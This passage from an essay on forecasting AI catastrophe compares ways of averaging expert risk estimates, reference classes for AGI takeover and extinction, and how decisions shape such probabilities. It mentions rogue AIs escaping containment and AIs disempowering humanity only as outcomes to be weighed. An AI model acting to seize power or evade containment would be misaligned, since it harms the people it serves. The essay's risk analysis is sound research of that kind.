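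For a single bet, 25% is the right answer. Suppose there are two bags of 200 balls, one with 100 black balls and the other with one. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws a ball from it. In 400 rounds, they would use each bag about 200 times and draw about 101 black balls, or about 25%. An insurer who charged $5 to pay out $100 on a black ball would soon go bankrupt. Humanity gets only one takeoff, but it faces the same two sources of uncertainty, so its chance of disaster is also the arithmetic mean.

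Geometric means can be useful for combining different people's estimates of the same probability. If three experts say 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 100, while the arithmetic mean of 3.7% depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The geometric mean makes sense if the experts have similar evidence and differ mostly through random error, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It makes less sense if they have different theories and one of them is right.

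The geometric mean is also very sensitive to confident sceptics. If 99 people say 50% and one says 0%, the mean is zero. Bates had to change every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before calculating it.

Bates accepts that people could reasonably argue about which average to use. Bates also says the arithmetic mean of the simulations was much higher, roughly in line with the 15% suggested by the Future Fund, the grant-maker whose essay contest Bates had entered. Someone who wants a probability to act on should therefore use the arithmetic mean or the 18.7% instead of 1.6%.

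Another problem is that the simulations combine one person's answer about alignment with another's answer about whether people could contain a rogue AI, as if the two were unrelated. But someone who expects AIs to be hard to align may also expect them to be hard to contain. If half of the respondents gave 90% for each of two steps and the other half gave 10% for each, mixing their answers at random would give an average risk of 25%, while keeping each person's answers together would give 41%. When Bates asked respondents for the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying, and correlations between answers may partly explain the difference.

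Bates's main point holds despite these criticisms. An average risk of 15–20% can come from a mixture of very safe and very dangerous possibilities, and if it does, research that helps people tell which they face would be very valuable.

### Where could *q* come from?

Forecasters often base a starting probability on how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. A couple wondering whether their new restaurant will survive might start from the share of new restaurants that close within three years. Several past events resemble the arrival of superintelligence in some respects, but none is very similar to it.

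*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares AGI with what humans did to other species, earlier inventions that people feared, other proposed threats to humanity, and defects in products such as cars and drugs. Depending on how one combines them, these comparisons give a chance of between 0.01% and about 17% that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. Averages range from 0.03% to 4%.

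The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. In these comparisons, the arrival of a much more intelligent species drove an average of about 7% of species to extinction, and 67% in the worst case. The average for other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, was 0.005%.

Even within one class, nothing in the historical record shows which way of counting inventions is correct. Freitas-Groff used a standard rule under which, if humanity has survived *n* threatening inventions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). Counting seven broad types of invention gives 6%, while counting eighty separate inventions gives 0.6%.

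Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. None of the comparisons gives much support to extremely high estimates or to claims that the risk is too small to consider.

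A person without a good reference class might instead divide the probability evenly among the possible outcomes, but the answer then depends on which outcomes they list. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, *q* is 50%. Splitting survival into disempowerment and eutopia lowers it to 33%, and adding permanent human dictatorship lowers it to 25%. The actual danger from AIs doesn't depend on the list, so this method can't supply a neutral answer.

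The table shows what different values of *q* would do to the pessimist and the sceptic, if everything else about them stayed the same:

| *q* | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, the lowest figure from reference classes | 79% | 0.09% |
| 4%, the top of the range of averages | 80% | 0.5% |
| 17%, the highest figure from reference classes | 83% | 1.8% |
| 33%, an even split among three outcomes | 86% | 3.4% |
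| 50%, an even split between two outcomes | 89% | 5.1% |

The pessimist's estimate changes by only ten percentage points, while the sceptic's becomes more than fifty times as large. A pessimist who wants a better estimate should therefore spend time checking the model, but a sceptic should give at least as much thought to what would happen if the model were wrong as to the model itself.

A reference class is only a first approximation to *q*, because *q* also depends on how the model fails. If the pessimist is wrong because AIs turn out to care slightly about people, extinction would be unlikely, but humanity might well lose nearly all its power. If the pessimist is wrong because alignment is easy, eutopia becomes much more likely. Freitas-Groff's comparisons also suggest that AI is more likely to gain control of resources than to kill everyone. In these comparisons, AGI gains an average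 of 16–26% of the resources people now control, but that share is not the chance that humanity is permanently disempowered.

Soares, who thinks a good outcome needs a long list of things to go right, might reject all of these values as too low. If extinction were 80% likely even when the pessimist's model failed, the overall estimate would be 95%. Two people could thus doubt the same argument equally and still reach different estimates, because one of them thinks most of the alternatives also lead to extinction.

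### When extreme confidence is reasonable

This reasoning still allows people to be very confident, despite some critics' worries, because they can often check an argument in several independent ways. Ord and colleagues admire how Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Several physical theories predict that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar ones made by cosmic rays. If both arguments failed, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

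If each argument had a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 8,000. If all three depended on the same assumption about gravity, that chance would be at least as high as the chance that the assumption was wrong.

The main claims in the case for near-certain extinction are steps in one argument, so an error in one could undermine the conclusion. More evidence that training gives AIs the wrong aims wouldn't protect the conclusion if those aims didn't lead AIs to kill people. Sceptics' arguments depend less on each other. For example, killing everyone could be physically hard even if new technology spread quickly. But most of their arguments assume that AIs won't be overwhelmingly more capable than the people and machines opposing them, so several could fail at once if that assumption is wrong.

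The physicist Nielsen (2023) writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that confident pessimists can also easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. In the 1970s many people expected population growth to end in disaster. Cities, birth control and better farming have since removed most of the danger, and people in some countries now worry that too few children are being born. Nielsen had hoped that unexpected progress would also make worries about superintelligence obsolete, but by 2023 he thought the problem was quickly getting worse.

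### Can averaging make forecasts too timid?

People who combine forecasts have often made them more accurate by moving the average further from 50%. Suppose four people start at even odds on whether a company will go bankrupt. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the company will go bankrupt as if it won't. Each should now estimate 67%, so the average is also 67%. But someone who knew all four pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. The average is too low because it reflects the strength of only one piece of evidence.

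This argument works only if people have different evidence. Forecasters of AI takeoff have mostly read the same essays and seen the same experiments, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident. Moving the average towards 0% or 100% would also have made some past mistakes worse. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it went on to achieve, and this adjustment would have pushed their estimate even closer to zero.

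The argument also doesn't apply to one person's mixture of models. The forecaster with three models already knows all the evidence behind them. The models are rival explanations of that evidence and can't all be right, so the forecaster has no reason to push the mixed estimate towards an extreme.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Many published estimates already allow for model uncertainty. Carlsmith, for example, tried to include the two broader doubts when choosing the six probabilities. Adjusting the resulting 5% for those doubts would count them twice. Before using the formula, readers therefore need to know whether a forecaster is reporting *p* or *P*.

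*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends reporting both the probability a person reaches through their own reasoning and the one they settle on after considering the views of equally well-informed people. For example, a person might put an event at 80% on their own reasoning but settle on 60%. The first number is usually more useful to others because it shows what the person's own thinking adds.

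Publishing only the adjusted estimate can distort a debate. Suppose Maya's own reasoning gives 80% and Tom's gives 40%. If both know this and trust each other's reasoning as much as their own, they should both move to 60%. But if Maya adjusts first and announces 60%, Tom may take that as her independent view and move halfway towards it, to 50%. He has then given his own reasoning three-quarters of the weight without realising it.

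This may be happening on a larger scale in AI forecasting. A researcher who defers to colleagues publishes a moderate figure, and those colleagues then treat it as new evidence for a moderate estimate.

### Probabilities that depend on choices

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people still have to use rough and disputed probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but their managers still had to choose between launching as planned and delaying.

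Nielsen objects for a different reason. He believes superintelligence is a serious risk to humanity, but considers "probability of doom" a badly misleading idea because people's actions could make disaster either almost inevitable within decades or extremely unlikely. He was frustrated to hear employees of AI companies talk about their probabilities as though their own decisions made no difference.

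This is a good objection to basing a decision on one number, but it doesn't make forecasts meaningless. People can estimate how others will act, just as they estimate whether a government will raise taxes. They can also give a separate probability for each course of action. Greenblatt, for example, put the risk of takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan and 75% with hardly any effort. Each of those estimates still needs an allowance for the chance that the model behind it is wrong.

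Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a leading company delays its next model for a year and 40% if it doesn't. An outsider who thinks the company is equally likely to do either should put the risk at 25%. The company's chief executive needs the 10% and the 40% to decide whether to delay. An executive who quotes 25% and goes ahead without delaying is treating their own decision as if it were equally likely to go either way.
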